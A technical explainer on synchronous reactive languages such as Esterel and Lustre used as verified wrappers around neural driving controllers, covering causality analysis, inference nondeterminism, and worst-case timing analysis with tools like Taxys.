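# Synchronous reactive languages as a verified wrapper around neural controllers

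## Synchronous programs, learned controllers and the wrapper between them

A synchronous language is a programming language for software that must keep pace with a physical process, such as an aircraft's flight or a nuclear reactor's shutdown. French research groups designed the three classic ones, Esterel, Lustre and Signal, in the 1980s. A synchronous program advances in discrete steps, and the same sequence of inputs always produces the same sequence of outputs. The program's mathematical meaning is simple enough for a software tool to prove that certain bad outcomes can never occur.

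Neural networks now control machines too, but they rarely come with proofs of that kind. One way to use both is to let a network propose actions while a synchronous program decides what reaches the machine. The network is called the *policy*, and it maps observations to proposed actions. The synchronous program is the *wrapper*, and all the policy's inputs and outputs pass through it. Control engineers call the machine and the physics that governs it the *plant*.

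### Reactive systems and ticks

Control software is *reactive*, meaning that it responds continuously to its environment at a pace the environment sets. A car's controller, for example, must respond to an obstacle before the car reaches it. A compiler is not reactive, because it reads its input, computes and stops. Neither is a web server, which responds continuously but can keep a visitor waiting another second for a page.

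A synchronous program divides its execution into *ticks*. In each tick it reads its inputs, computes, and emits its outputs. A clock can start the ticks at a fixed period, or an arriving event can start them. Inside the program, information travels as *signals*, named events that are present or absent in each tick and may carry a value.

Synchronous languages deliberately ignore the time computation takes. Under the *synchrony hypothesis*, each tick finishes before the next inputs matter, so it can be treated as taking no time. For programs that run at a fixed period, Garoche and Pesin (2026) write in *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* that one execution has to "fit" inside the period. If two programs start a period together, the order in which they finish makes no difference as long as both have written their outputs before the next period begins.

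The hypothesis makes *determinism* possible, meaning that the same input sequence gives the same output sequence. Programs with several parallel threads lose this property easily. Suppose one thread in a car stores the newest proposed acceleration while another reads the stored value and commands the brakes. If the reader happens to run first, the brakes receive the old value; if the writer runs first, they receive the new one. Gonnord, Henrio and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Parallelism and Determinism*, define a race condition as this sort of conflict, in which two actions are both possible and lead to different executions. Synchronous languages rule it out. As Berry and Rieg (2019), in *Towards Coq-verified Esterel Semantics and Compiling*, explain, the inputs stay frozen for the whole tick and writes to a shared signal come before reads of it, so every parallel part of the program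 sees the same values. (Gérard Berry led the design of Esterel.)

*Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (Kenwright, Roop and colleagues, 2026) describes a synchronous program as a Mealy machine with a set of states, an initial state, and a function δ that takes the current state and inputs and returns the next state and the current outputs. If two runs start in the same state and receive the same inputs in tick 0, δ gives them the same outputs and the same next state. The same reasoning applies to every later tick, so the runs stay identical as long as their inputs match.

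Lustre code looks much like the equations that it implements. This fragment computes the speed of a car that starts at 20 m/s, with ticks of a tenth of a second:

```
node speed(a: real) returns (v: real);
let
  v = 20.0 -> pre v + 0.1 * pre a;
tel
```

The arrow separates the first tick's value from the rule for all later ticks, and `pre` reads a value from the previous tick. With accelerations of −8, −8, +2 and 0 m/s² in the first four ticks, the speeds are 20, 19.2, 18.4 and 18.6 m/s.

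### From French laboratories to aircraft and reactors

Berry and Rieg date Esterel to 1983, when most theorists of concurrency assumed that parallel processes must run asynchronously, each at its own pace. Its designers meant it for discrete control, such as handling modes, buttons and alarms. Paul Caspi and Nicolas Halbwachs developed Lustre, which builds on the equations and block diagrams that control engineers already used. Signal began as a language for signal-processing chips, with support from the French telephone service's research laboratory.

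Industry adopted synchronous programming early. *The Synchronous Languages 12 Years Later* (Benveniste, Caspi and colleagues, 2003) describes two French projects of the 1980s that needed highly safety-critical software: the Airbus A320, the first airliner with fly-by-wire controls, and a new series of nuclear power plants called N4. The two companies responsible found no suitable tools, so each built its own on synchronous dataflow principles. After some years neither wanted to keep maintaining a programming tool, and a software firm developed a commercial product, SCADE, to replace both. By 2003 engineers had used SCADE for the protection system of new French nuclear plants, part of the flight control software of the Airbus A340-600, and the track control system of the Hong Kong subway.

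Much of SCADE's appeal lies in its code generator, which turns the model into C. The first "qualified" version was released in 1999 (Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, *Scade 6*). Qualification means that developers don't have to check separately that the generated code matches the model, which would otherwise be a large part of the work of certification. The generator meets the standards for software in aircraft (DO-178C), railways (EN 50128), nuclear plants (IEC 60880) and road vehicles (ISO 26262). SCADE now belongs to Ansys, part of Synopsys, and its users include the automotive industry (Lapouge, 2025, *Key Improvements in Ansys Embedded Software 2025 R2*). A control program for a car would therefore be ordinary work for these tools, except for the neural network inside it.

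### What a model checker can prove, and why a network resists it

Engineers can state a requirement on a synchronous program as a second synchronous program, an *observer*, which runs beside the first and raises an alarm when the requirement fails. An observer can catch a violation while the system is running, but it can't confirm that the requirement will *always* hold, because that would take knowledge of an infinite future. For that, engineers can use a *model checker*, a tool that either proves automatically that no reachable state of a model violates the requirement or produces a trace of inputs that leads to a violation. Garoche and Pesin use the example of a program that keeps a running sum, which should never be negative if the inputs have never been negative. A model checker proves this property at once, but the property can still fail on a real processor, where a large enough sum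 overflows and comes out negative. Many model checkers assume integers with no upper limit. The proof applies only to the model, so someone has to make sure that the model resembles the machine.

A neural policy is also a function, from observations to a proposed action. It is a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear operations, and a training procedure sets the coefficients by adjusting them until the outputs score well. *RT-VLA* (2026) surveys vision-language-action models for driving, which map visual observations, instructions in ordinary language and the driving context to driving behaviour. Some of them output a planned route and a series of speed targets. Alpamayo 1.5, a model of this type, has 10 billion parameters.

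A conventional controller, by contrast, can be simple enough to check by hand. In a case study by Kenwright and colleagues, the follower car sets its acceleration with a one-line formula based on the gap and the two cars' speeds. When both cars travel at 20 m/s and are 26 m apart, the formula returns exactly zero. A neural network of any substantial size can't be checked by hand like this, even if it is written in a synchronous language. *Relaxed activation analysis of dataflow networks* (Gaudelier, Cohen and Potop Butucaru, 2026) presents convolutional layers, recurrent layers and a small mixture of experts (a network that activates only some of its parts for a given input) written directly in Lustre, in a few lines each. These programs have a precise meaning and a fixed order of evaluation, but neither property ensures that a network used as a controller will output a sensible acceleration.

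Proving that a neural controller behaves sensibly requires first writing down what "sensible" means. Ordinary programs have natural properties to specify, such as termination. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that it can be unclear what correctness means for a network, and that if we could specify it, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". Safety requirements for machines with learned components also tend to be scattered across regulations, engineering documents, incident reports and unwritten expectations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this problem the specification bottleneck.

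Some tools try to prove that a network satisfies a precisely stated property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of a yearly competition that compares these tools on scalability and speed. The properties are usually modest, for example that a small change to the input does not change the answer, or that the output stays within bounds. Even then, the guarantees often rest on simplified assumptions or heavy computation, according to *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026). A property such as "brake hard whenever the obstacle is closer than 10 m" is easy to write for a network that receives the distance as a number, but much harder for one that receives camera images, because nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show an obstacle closer than 10 m.

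### A car and an obstacle

The running example is a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, which it must never reach. The wrapper runs with a tick of 100 ms, and in each tick the policy proposes an acceleration between −8 m/s² (emergency braking) and +2 m/s².

Write d(n) for the distance to the obstacle in metres at the start of tick n, v(n) for the speed, and a(n) for the acceleration that the car actually applies during the tick. If the acceleration stays constant within the tick, then

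d(n+1) = d(n) − 0.1·v(n) − 0.005·a(n)

v(n+1) = v(n) + 0.1·a(n)

with the exception that a braking car stops at speed zero and stays there. The requirement is d(n) > 0 for every n. Since the car never reverses, the distance never grows, so a positive distance at the end of a tick means that it was positive throughout.

This is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens, and a finite trace is enough to show a violation. A car that never moves satisfies it. The example does not include a *liveness property*, a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "the car eventually arrives".

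At 20 m/s the car covers 1.96 m in one tick under full braking and 2.01 m under full acceleration, so the controller's choice changes the distance covered in that tick by at most five centimetres. Its effect on speed lasts longer, and a proposal that looks harmless now can use up room the car needs later. The example leaves the starting distance unspecified because what the wrapper can achieve depends heavily on it.

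### Two kinds of scheduling rule

People use the phrase "scheduling rule" for two quite different things, and a good deal of confusion about wrappers comes from mixing them up.

Within a tick, the program must settle a signal's status before it runs anything that depends on that signal. This *ordering rule* doesn't involve physical time. In the car, the wrapper receives the policy's proposal, decides whether it is acceptable, and emits a command to the brakes or the engine. Each step depends on the one before, so they must run in that order, whatever their order in the source text. The Signal team at IRISA, a research institute in Rennes, considers this requirement the key point of the synchronous approach. Lustre's compiler finds a valid order by sorting the equations according to their dependencies, while Esterel uses a subtler criterion called constructive causality. Both compilers reject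 a program they cannot order before it runs.

Under a *timing rule*, the computation of each tick must finish before a deadline in physical time, here 100 ms. This cannot be checked from the program text alone, because execution time depends on the processor. Colaço and colleagues describe how engineers first check determinism and freedom from deadlock on the idealised model, then verify that the implementation is fast enough, which requires an upper bound on its execution time.

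A program can satisfy the ordering rule and still break the timing rule. If the wrapper performs its three steps in order but takes 300 ms, the trace of signals looks correct, but the car travels about 6 m without a new command.

A tick that contains a large neural policy is likely to overrun its deadline. Alpamayo 1.5 takes 717 ms to make a decision on a current high-end graphics processor, and a car moving at 20 m/s travels about 14 m in that time. *FlashDrive* (2026) presents optimisations that reduce this to 151 ms, which still misses a 100 ms deadline. Decision time can also vary greatly within one model. In a comparison of driving policies in *AutoMoT* (2026), AutoVLA takes 1,072 ms in its fast mode and 10,518 ms in its slow mode. AutoMoT takes 117 ms when the whole model runs in step, and 37 ms when its slower reasoning part runs separately from the part that generates actions.

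### Which guarantees carry over

Suppose engineers have written the wrapper in Lustre or Esterel and proved properties of it. Which of those properties also hold for the whole system, including the policy and the car?

Some guarantees carry over to a learned controller with almost no extra work. If a model checker proves that the wrapper only emits accelerations between −8 and +2 m/s², then a request for +5 m/s² cannot reach the engine, however badly the policy was trained, because the wrapper alone controls the signal that the proof covers.

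Determinism carries over only in a weaker form, because the wrapper is a function of its inputs and the policy's proposal is one of them. Two replays of the same drive with identical camera images produce identical commands only if identical proposals reach the wrapper in the same ticks. The commands can therefore differ if the policy takes one second to answer in the first run and ten in the second, even if it proposes the same acceleration both times.

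The most important property, d(n) > 0, is even harder to prove because it concerns a physical distance. The wrapper can measure that distance only through sensors and change it only through the brakes and the engine, so any proof must include assumptions about all of these and about what the policy might output.

One could try to obtain the missing assumption from the network itself. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) proposes deriving a narrower specification for the network from the safety property of the whole system, then proving separately that the network meets this specification and that meeting it is enough to guarantee the safety property. The paper identifies only one earlier attempt to verify a system in this way. The wrapper design requires less of the network because it relies instead on a program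 that engineers can read and check. This program may pass on the policy's proposed action, correct it, or hand the car to a *fallback controller*, a simple, verified controller that takes over when the policy's action is unsafe or late.

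## How Esterel fixes the order of events inside a tick

The ordering rule (settle a signal before using it) is fairly easy to follow in Lustre, because a single equation defines each variable. It is harder to follow in Esterel, because several parts of a program may emit the same signal, and other parts may react when none of them does.

### The statements and the ABRO program

An Esterel program consists of statements, and control moves from one to the next. Here p and q stand for any statement and S for any signal:

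- `emit S` makes S present for the current tick and finishes at once.
- `present S then p else q end` runs p if S is present in this tick and q if it is absent.
- `pause` stops until the next tick.
- `p ; q` runs p and starts q in the same tick in which p finishes.
- `p || q` starts p and q together and finishes when both have finished.
- `loop p end` runs p again each time it finishes.
- `abort p when S` runs p and kills it in the first later tick in which S is present.

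Of these statements, only `pause` uses up ticks by itself. Tardieu's *Goto and Concurrency* gives the example `emit A; pause; emit B; emit C; pause; emit D`, which emits A in the first tick, B and C together in the second, and D in the third. A signal is absent in any tick where nothing emits it, whatever its status was in earlier ticks.

Programmers build richer statements from these. `await S` waits for the next tick in which S is present, and `loop p each R` starts p at once, then kills and restarts it whenever R occurs. Both appear in ABRO, the "Hello World" of synchronous programming according to von Hanxleden (2020), in *Synchronous Languages*. ABRO has inputs A, B and R and an output O. It emits O as soon as A and B have both occurred, and starts over when R occurs:

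```
loop
  [ await A || await B ];
  emit O
each R
```

In a car, A and B could be a fresh distance reading and a fresh proposal from the policy, O the signal to check the proposal, and R the driver taking over. Berry (2000), in *The Esterel v5 Language Primer*, runs the program on these inputs:

| Tick | Inputs present | O | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | absent | Both `await` statements start |
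| 1 | A | absent | `await A` finishes |
| 2 | B | present | `await B` finishes, and `emit O` runs in the same tick |
| 3 | R | absent | The loop restarts |
| 4 | A, B | present | Both `await` statements finish together |
| 5 | none | absent | The body has finished, so the program waits for R |
| 6 | A, B, R | absent | The loop restarts, and the new `await` statements ignore this tick's A and B |

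If A, B and R arrive in the same tick while ABRO is still waiting for A and B, the program does not emit O, because `abort` stops its body from running in the tick when R arrives. Esterel also has `weak abort`, which lets the body run one last time in that tick, so the program would emit O. In a wrapper, this choice determines whether the policy's proposal still reaches the brakes in the tick when the driver takes over.

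An engineer could also draw ABRO as an automaton, with a circle for each state and an arrow for each combination of inputs. But the automaton needs a separate state for each set of inputs that may already have arrived. As von Hanxleden points out, the length of a program that waits for n inputs grows in proportion to n, while the automaton has on the order of 2ⁿ states.

### Emitters run before tests

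Here is a small wrapper for the car. Its input `TooClose` is present when the obstacle is too close. It outputs `Brake` when the car should brake and `Pass` when the car should use the policy's proposal.

```
signal Unsafe in
  present TooClose then emit Unsafe end
||
  present Unsafe then emit Brake else emit Pass end
end signal
```

The two branches run in parallel, but the test of `Unsafe` has to wait until the program knows whether the other branch emits it.

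A single emission makes a signal present, so a test for the signal can proceed as soon as one emitter has run, but the program must rule out every emitter before it can treat the signal as absent. When several parts of a program emit values on one signal in the same tick, Esterel combines them with a function that the programmer names, and no reader gets the result until every emitter has either run or been ruled out. For example, if three safety checks each emit a maximum acceleration and the program takes the smallest, it can't send the command until each check has either emitted its limit or been ruled out.

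### Programs with no answer, and programs with two

Some programs make the ordering rule impossible to follow. The simplest, from Berry's primer, has one output O and this body:

```
present O else emit O end
```

If O is absent, the program emits it, which makes it present. If O is present, nothing emits it, which makes it absent. Neither status is consistent. Changing one word gives the opposite problem:

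```
present O then emit O end
```

Now O can be present, because the program then emits it, or absent, because then nothing emits it. The program does not determine which.

Mistakes like these are easy to make in larger programs. Suppose an engineer adds a third branch to the car's wrapper, `present Pass else emit Unsafe end`, so that any tick without permission to pass counts as unsafe. When the obstacle is far away, the program has two consistent outcomes. In one, `Pass` is present, `Unsafe` is absent and the car follows the policy. In the other, `Pass` is absent and `Unsafe` is present, each because of the other, and the car brakes unnecessarily.

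The usual fix is to test the signal's status in the previous tick. If the test uses `pre(O)` instead of `O`, the program that had no solution emits O in every other tick. Berry advises anyone who finds an unintended cycle to check first for a missing `pre`.

### What a program must do and what it cannot do

Berry calls a program *logically correct* if it has exactly one consistent outcome, and argues that this criterion accepts some programs that make no sense as a sequence of steps. One of them is `present O then emit O else emit O end`. O has to be present, since both branches emit it. But the program can't run either branch until it has tested whether O is present, and that test can't finish until one of the branches has emitted O.

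Esterel therefore uses a stricter criterion, *constructive causality*. At the start of a tick the inputs are known and every other signal is unknown. The analysis then adds facts one at a time:

- A signal becomes present once the program *must* emit it, meaning that control has certainly reached an `emit` for it.
- A signal becomes absent once the program *cannot* emit it, meaning that the known facts rule out every `emit` for it.
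- A test of an unknown signal stays blocked.

If these steps determine the status of every signal for every input and every reachable state, the program is *constructive* and the compiler accepts it. The analysis does not allow assuming a status and then checking it for consistency, or inferring that something happens because it would happen in either branch.

Suppose `TooClose` is absent in the original two-branch wrapper. The test guarding the only `emit Unsafe` fails, so the program cannot emit `Unsafe`, and the analysis marks it absent. The other test can then take its `else` branch and emit `Pass`. `Brake` becomes absent because its only `emit` is in the branch not taken. With the cautious third branch added, the analysis stops after `TooClose`. The new branch is waiting for `Pass`, so the analysis cannot establish either that the program must emit `Unsafe` or that it cannot. The compiler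 rejects the program, and it rejects all three one-line examples about O for the same reason.

The analysis gives one outcome per tick because facts only accumulate. A present signal stays present for the rest of the tick, and establishing one fact never blocks another, so the order of the available steps doesn't affect the outcome. Berry and Rieg proved this in Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof, for a version of the semantics that breaks a tick into very small steps. They showed, in a proof with 278 cases, that whenever two different steps are possible, the resulting states can both reach the same later state. They also showed that the process always ends, since each step reduces the missing information. This version did not yet cover loops, but their separate proof that the constructive semantics is deterministic did.

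Reacting to the absence of a signal makes this difficult. Liquori, Mendler and Stolze (2026), in *Determinacy with Priorities up to Clocks*, note that Robin Milner's classic theory of when concurrent processes give a single result cannot express such reactions compositionally (by building a program's meaning from the meanings of its parts). They add priorities and clocks to Milner's calculus so that it can encode Esterel.

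### Stricter and looser rules

Lustre avoids the analysis by banning instantaneous cycles. *Secure Information Flow Typing in LUSTRE* (2022) explains that the dependencies between nodes must form a graph without cycles. If x depends on y and y on x, at least one must use the other's value from an earlier tick. The order the compiler finds then works in every tick.

The ban also excludes some sensible programs. Berry gives the example of stations in a ring that share a communication bus. A token marks the station that is first in line and moves on by one station each tick. A station that does not need the bus passes its turn to its neighbour, so each station's signal depends on the previous station's, all the way round. The cycle is harmless in any given tick because the station with the token does not wait for the previous station. But since the token moves, no single order works for every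 tick. Lustre rejects this program, although Esterel accepts it. Berry still recommends acyclic programs where possible because they compile much faster. A wrapper that reads a proposal, checks it and sends a command has no obvious need for cycles, so Lustre's rule would hardly restrict it.

Frédéric Boussinot's reactive model, which the languages SL and ReactiveML adopted, has a looser rule. Programs react to a signal's presence in the same tick, but to its absence only in the next one. Amadio, Boudol and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reactive concurrent programming revisited* that this delay avoids Esterel's causality cycles. The program that emits O when O is absent now has a clear meaning, because O stays absent in one tick and the program emits it in the next.

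*Tempo* (Dabrowski, 2026) implements this model as an OCaml library. Its scheduler runs every task that can make progress, and it waits until none is left before treating the remaining signals as absent and preparing the reactions for the next tick. The library is convenient, but in a test with 1,024 simulated sensor processes it took 15.7 ms, while two builds of ReactiveML took 4.9 and 6.1 ms. The paper leaves a proof of the scheduler's correctness to future work.

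In the car, the looser rule would delay every reaction to absence by one tick, or 100 ms. Braking when `Unsafe` is present would still happen in the same tick, but `Pass` would come a tick late because it is a reaction to absence. That may be tolerable. The delay is more worrying if the wrapper is meant to brake when no proposal arrives from the policy, since that is also a reaction to absence. At 20 m/s, the car would travel another 2 m before it started braking than it would with Esterel. A programmer can avoid the delay to `Pass` by having the safety check emit either `Safe` or `Unsafe` in every tick, so that both passing and braking depend on the presence of a signal.

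### From source code to a running program

Esterel's parallel branches don't need parallel threads at run time because the compiler can work out their order in advance. Berry's history of the compilers describes three ways to do this. Version 3 turned a program into one large automaton, which was fast but unmanageable for big programs because the number of states exploded. Version 4 translated each statement into a piece of digital circuit, with wires for signals and registers to store where control had paused. The circuit stayed small, but the compiler rejected every program with a cycle, including good ones that version 3 had accepted. Users complained, and the designers could not convince them that their programming habits were at fault. Version 5 introduced the constructive analysis.

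In physical terms, a program is constructive exactly when the voltages in its corresponding circuit settle, whatever the delays in the wires and gates. The program that emits O in both branches corresponds to the equation O = O or not O. In ordinary logic the only solution is O = true, but with some delays the circuit never settles.

To produce software, the version 5 compiler can write the circuit's equations as sequential C, in sorted order. For a module M, the surrounding code calls `M_I_A()` to record that input A is present, then `M()` to run the tick. `M()` calls a function for each output signal that the program emits. The surrounding code must not call any input function while `M()` is running, so a proposal that arrives from the policy partway through a tick has to wait in a buffer until the next one. Lustre compilers produce similar code. In the intermediate language that Garoche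 and Pesin describe, each node becomes an object with a `reset` method and a `step` method that computes one tick.

Berry and Rieg set out to prove these translations correct at every level, from the definition of Esterel down to circuits or C code. They proved that every reaction the constructive semantics allows is also logically consistent. They also proved the constructive semantics equivalent to a *state semantics*, which leaves the program text unchanged and marks where control has paused, much as a circuit's registers do. Their abstract mentions a further proof linking the state semantics to the small-step version, but the section for it contains only "TODO", and they leave the step to circuits for a later paper. The work covers a core language whose signals carry no values.

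Verified compilation is further along for Lustre. Its compiler Vélus translates programs into a subset of C, with a proof in Coq (now called Rocq) that the result behaves like the source, as *The CoCompiler* (2025) describes. CompCert, a verified C compiler, then compiles that C code. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), the final theorem relates a Lustre node directly to the generated assembly code. An engineer who wants a machine-checked proof from the wrapper's source to the processor's instructions would therefore do better to write the wrapper in Lustre.

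### Calling a neural network inside a tick

Esterel programs usually handle most data processing by calling functions written in another language, typically C. The wrapper could call a policy as one of these functions, passing it an observation and getting back an acceleration. The compiler does not analyze the function's code. It assumes that the function returns immediately, always gives the same result for the same arguments, and has no hidden side effects.

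An example in Lustre shows what can go wrong:

```
a   = policy(obs);
cmd = if a <= limit then a else -8.0;
```

Lustre's *substitution principle* makes a variable interchangeable with the expression that defines it. Someone could therefore replace `a` with `policy(obs)` in the second line, which would then contain two calls to the policy. If the limit is 0 and the policy returns −3 for the comparison and +2 for the command, the car speeds up on an unchecked value. The two versions would behave identically if the policy always returned the same output for the same input.

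A network can meet this requirement if its weights and the order of its arithmetic operations are fixed, because its output then depends only on its input. But many policies sample their output from a probability distribution, so two calls with the same observation can return different accelerations. The engineer can fix this by passing the random seed as an additional argument.

Parallel arithmetic is harder to make repeatable. Computers round after nearly every operation on decimal fractions, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums among many threads. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two ways that software frameworks add further variation: they automatically select the fastest algorithm, and some operations add partial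 results in whatever order they arrive. Higher precision reduces the differences but does not guarantee their removal, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

Most of these differences are harmless, since braking at −3.0000001 m/s² is not noticeably different from braking at −3 m/s². They matter when a network chooses among options with nearly equal scores and its next steps depend on that choice. Language models do this as they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites evidence that their outputs can diverge significantly across batch sizes and processor types, even when the models always pick the most probable token.

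How serious the problem is depends on where the policy runs. On a shared server, the order of additions can depend on how many requests the server is handling together. *DiFR* (2025) explains that in mixture-of-experts models, the result can even depend on the content of other users' requests, which the wrapper can neither observe nor control. A policy on the car's own computer avoids this dependence on other users' requests. *DiFR* also describes routines that give identical results as long as the model, software and device stay the same.

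Running the network on a different device can change its results. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, the same result on the same machine, from bitwise reproducibility, exactly the same result on different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that a single GPU is typically deterministic, but different GPU models may use different routines for the same multiplication. An engineer who reruns a drive on an office workstation may therefore get different proposals than the car did. Integer addition involves no rounding, so sums come out the same in any order unless they overflow. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) applies this to small ARM processors, where 8-bit integer arithmetic makes the results independent of which routine the software selects.

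A recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier observations, so its output depends on previous calls as well as on its arguments. Once someone notices this hidden state, an engineer can make it an explicit argument and result, and the wrapper can store it between ticks with `pre`. Shared resources are riskier than hidden state. If two networks in parallel branches draw from one random number generator, each one's result depends on which runs first. According to Berry, Esterel guarantees the order of calls only where control or a signal links them, and relying on any other order is an error.

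The wrapper can also avoid most of these problems by receiving the network's proposal as an input signal instead of calling the network as a function. The signal stays fixed for the whole tick, so the check and the command use the same number however the network produced it. Engineers can also record the signal and replay it later.

The remaining assumption is that the call returns at once, or in practice before the tick's deadline. Small networks can meet this deadline. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes an earlier project that compiled trained networks through Esterel into C and computed upper bounds on their running time on Patmos, a processor designed to make such bounds easy to find. That project produced predictable code only for simple layered networks. The paper's own tool also does so for convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Esterel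 has a separate statement, `exec`, that runs computations too long for a tick, such as those of the large driving models, alongside the program.

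## Proving that every tick finishes in time

Andalam, Roop and Girault state the timing rule in *Pruning Infeasible Paths for Tight WCRT Analysis of Synchronous Programs*. The longest computation in any tick must take less time than the shortest gap between events from the environment. In the car, that gap is 100 ms, and the computation includes any network called inside the tick.

To prove that every tick finishes in time, engineers look for a *worst-case execution time* (WCET), an upper bound on how long a piece of code can take on given hardware, whatever its inputs. Testing can't prove this, because a test only times the paths it runs.

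### How static analysis finds a bound

A static timing analysis examines the compiled program without running it. It splits the machine code into blocks that contain no branches and links them into a control-flow graph, in which each path is a possible run. It then assigns each block a number of clock cycles and searches for the path with the highest total. Every loop needs a maximum number of iterations, since otherwise the longest path would be infinite.

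Suppose the car's wrapper takes 40 cycles to read the proposed acceleration and 10 to compare it with a limit. It then takes either 5 cycles to pass the proposal on or 25 to replace it with a braking command. The bound uses the slower branch, so it is 40 + 10 + 25 = 75 cycles, or 1.5 microseconds on a 50 MHz processor.

Execution times depend on the hardware. On the MicroBlaze processor that Andalam and colleagues used, a condition that turns out false takes five extra cycles because the processor has to discard instructions it had already started. Caches make execution times harder to predict. A read is fast if the data is already in the cache and slow if it is not, and which one happens depends on what the program did before.

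Some processors also have *timing anomalies*, in which a faster step, such as finding data in the cache, makes the whole program slower. Adding up the worst-case times of the parts can then underestimate the worst case for the program. Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) explain in *MultiVic* that engineers can analyse the parts separately and combine the results if the hardware has no such anomalies. Patmos, the processor used for the Esterel-compiled networks, has a cache that holds whole functions, so the analysis only has to consider delays in fetching instructions when the program calls a function or returns from one.

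### Taxys: searching for missed deadlines

Bounding the running time of each function does not prove that a program meets its deadlines, because that also depends on when events arrive. *Taxys = Esterel + Kronos* (Bertin, Closse and colleagues, 2001) describes Taxys, a tool that automatically searches for arrival times that would make the program miss a deadline. The tool connects France Telecom's Esterel compiler to Kronos, a model checker from the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble.

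The engineer starts by annotating the Esterel program with times. Here is the developers' own small example, with names changed to suit the car:

```
loop
  await Reading   %{ R := age(Reading) }%;
  call filter()   %{ (20,25) }%
end loop
||
loop
  await Clock     %{ K := age(Clock) }%;
  call control()  %{ (10,15), K<=40 and R<=85 }%;
  emit Command
end loop
```

The annotations appear between `%{` and `}%`. The C function `filter` processes a distance reading in 20 to 25 ms, and `control` computes a command in 10 to 15 ms. R measures the age of the last reading the program consumed, and K measures the time since the clock event. When `control` finishes, at most 40 ms may have passed since the clock event, and the reading may be at most 85 ms old.

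The engineer then describes the environment in a second Esterel program. In this example, a reading arrives every 65 to 70 ms and a clock event every 100 ms. Because Esterel programs are deterministic, they cannot express a range like "65 to 70", so the developers added `npause`, a statement that waits for an unspecified time.

The engineer can mark an event as a *separator*, which means that two occurrences of it must never fall in the same tick. If a second occurrence arrives while the first is still waiting in the input buffer, the program has fallen behind its environment, and the model enters an error state. Taxys thus checks the synchrony hypothesis as well as the individual deadlines.

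The compiler generates a *timed automaton* from all this, a state machine with clocks that all advance at the same rate. The clocks limit when the automaton may change state; for example, it can leave the state "running `filter`" only 20 to 25 ms after entering it. Kronos explores the reachable *symbolic states*, each of which combines a program state with a set of inequalities on the clocks and so covers infinitely many exact times. If Kronos finds a missed deadline, it returns a trace that the engineer can replay step by step in a debugger.

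For the example, Taxys generates about 300 symbolic states in less than a second and finds no violation. This result can be checked by hand. A clock event that arrives just after `filter` starts waits up to 25 ms, and `control` then takes up to 15 ms, for a total of exactly 40 ms. A reading is oldest when `control` starts just before the next one arrives, 70 ms later, and `control` then takes 15 ms to finish, for a total of exactly 85 ms. If `filter` could take 26 ms, the program would fail.

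Taxys also found errors in Alcatel's software for the radio link of a mobile phone, which consisted of 815 lines of Esterel and 48,000 lines of C. Four scenarios among Alcatel's 62 test environments led to missed deadlines because the program called its functions in the wrong order. Small changes to the Esterel code fixed the problem. Order matters even when the total work stays the same. If one function takes 10 ms and has a deadline of 20 ms, and another takes 50 ms and has a deadline of 60 ms, both meet their deadlines only if the shorter one runs first.

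A second case study, a prototype phone that carried both voice and drawings, shows how quickly the search can grow. Its processor had 4,000 cycles for each audio sample and needed 3,900 of them. Compressing a drawing took up to 20,000 cycles, the length of five audio samples, so events piled up in the buffer. Closse, Poize and colleagues report in *TAXYS* that a five-event buffer overflowed but six was enough. With strictly periodic inputs, the proof for the six-event buffer took 10,849 symbolic states and 5 seconds. When drawings could arrive at irregular intervals, it took 633,472 states and almost 11 minutes. The developers then added a third source of events and gave up at more than 10 million states.

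The application closest to the running example is a platoon of automated cars at the University of California, Berkeley, which drove at about 29 m/s with gaps of 4 to 6 m. In *Building Models of Real-Time Systems from Application Software*, Sifakis, Tripakis and Yovine describe how the control part was rewritten in Esterel. Taxys explored all 2,022 symbolic states in under a second and confirmed that every periodic task finished before its next period.

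These proofs assume that the program runs as a single task on a single processor and that the execution times given for the C functions are correct. Closse and colleagues measured those times by profiling. If `filter` takes 30 ms on some rare input, the program can miss its deadline even though the proof is valid for the model.

Newer tools divide the work in the same way. In *PRETVM*, Lin, Jellum and colleagues (2024) compile part of Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating real-time components, into schedules with worst-case timing bounds. The user must supply a worst-case execution time for each reaction, the basic unit of code. Similarly, an engineer using Taxys could annotate `call policy()` with an execution-time interval, but would need another method to find the upper bound.

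### Counting cycles in PRET-C

PRET-C is a variant of C with ticks and parallel threads. Each thread marks the end of its share of a tick with the statement `EOT`. Andalam and colleagues computed the length of PRET-C ticks from the machine code.

The simplest safe method adds up the longest time each thread can take in a tick, but this can greatly overestimate the total. Suppose one thread alternates between 10 and 100 cycles while another alternates between 100 and 10. The method gives 200 cycles, although every tick takes 110.

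A model checker can determine which shares actually coincide. Andalam and colleagues turned each thread into an automaton that adds its costs to a shared counter. They checked whether the counter could exceed a given value at the end of any tick, and narrowed that value down by binary search. The model checker also tracked the program's variables. In their example, one thread sets x to 2 and tests whether x < z after the main program has set z to 3, so the `else` branch can never run and its cost isn't counted.

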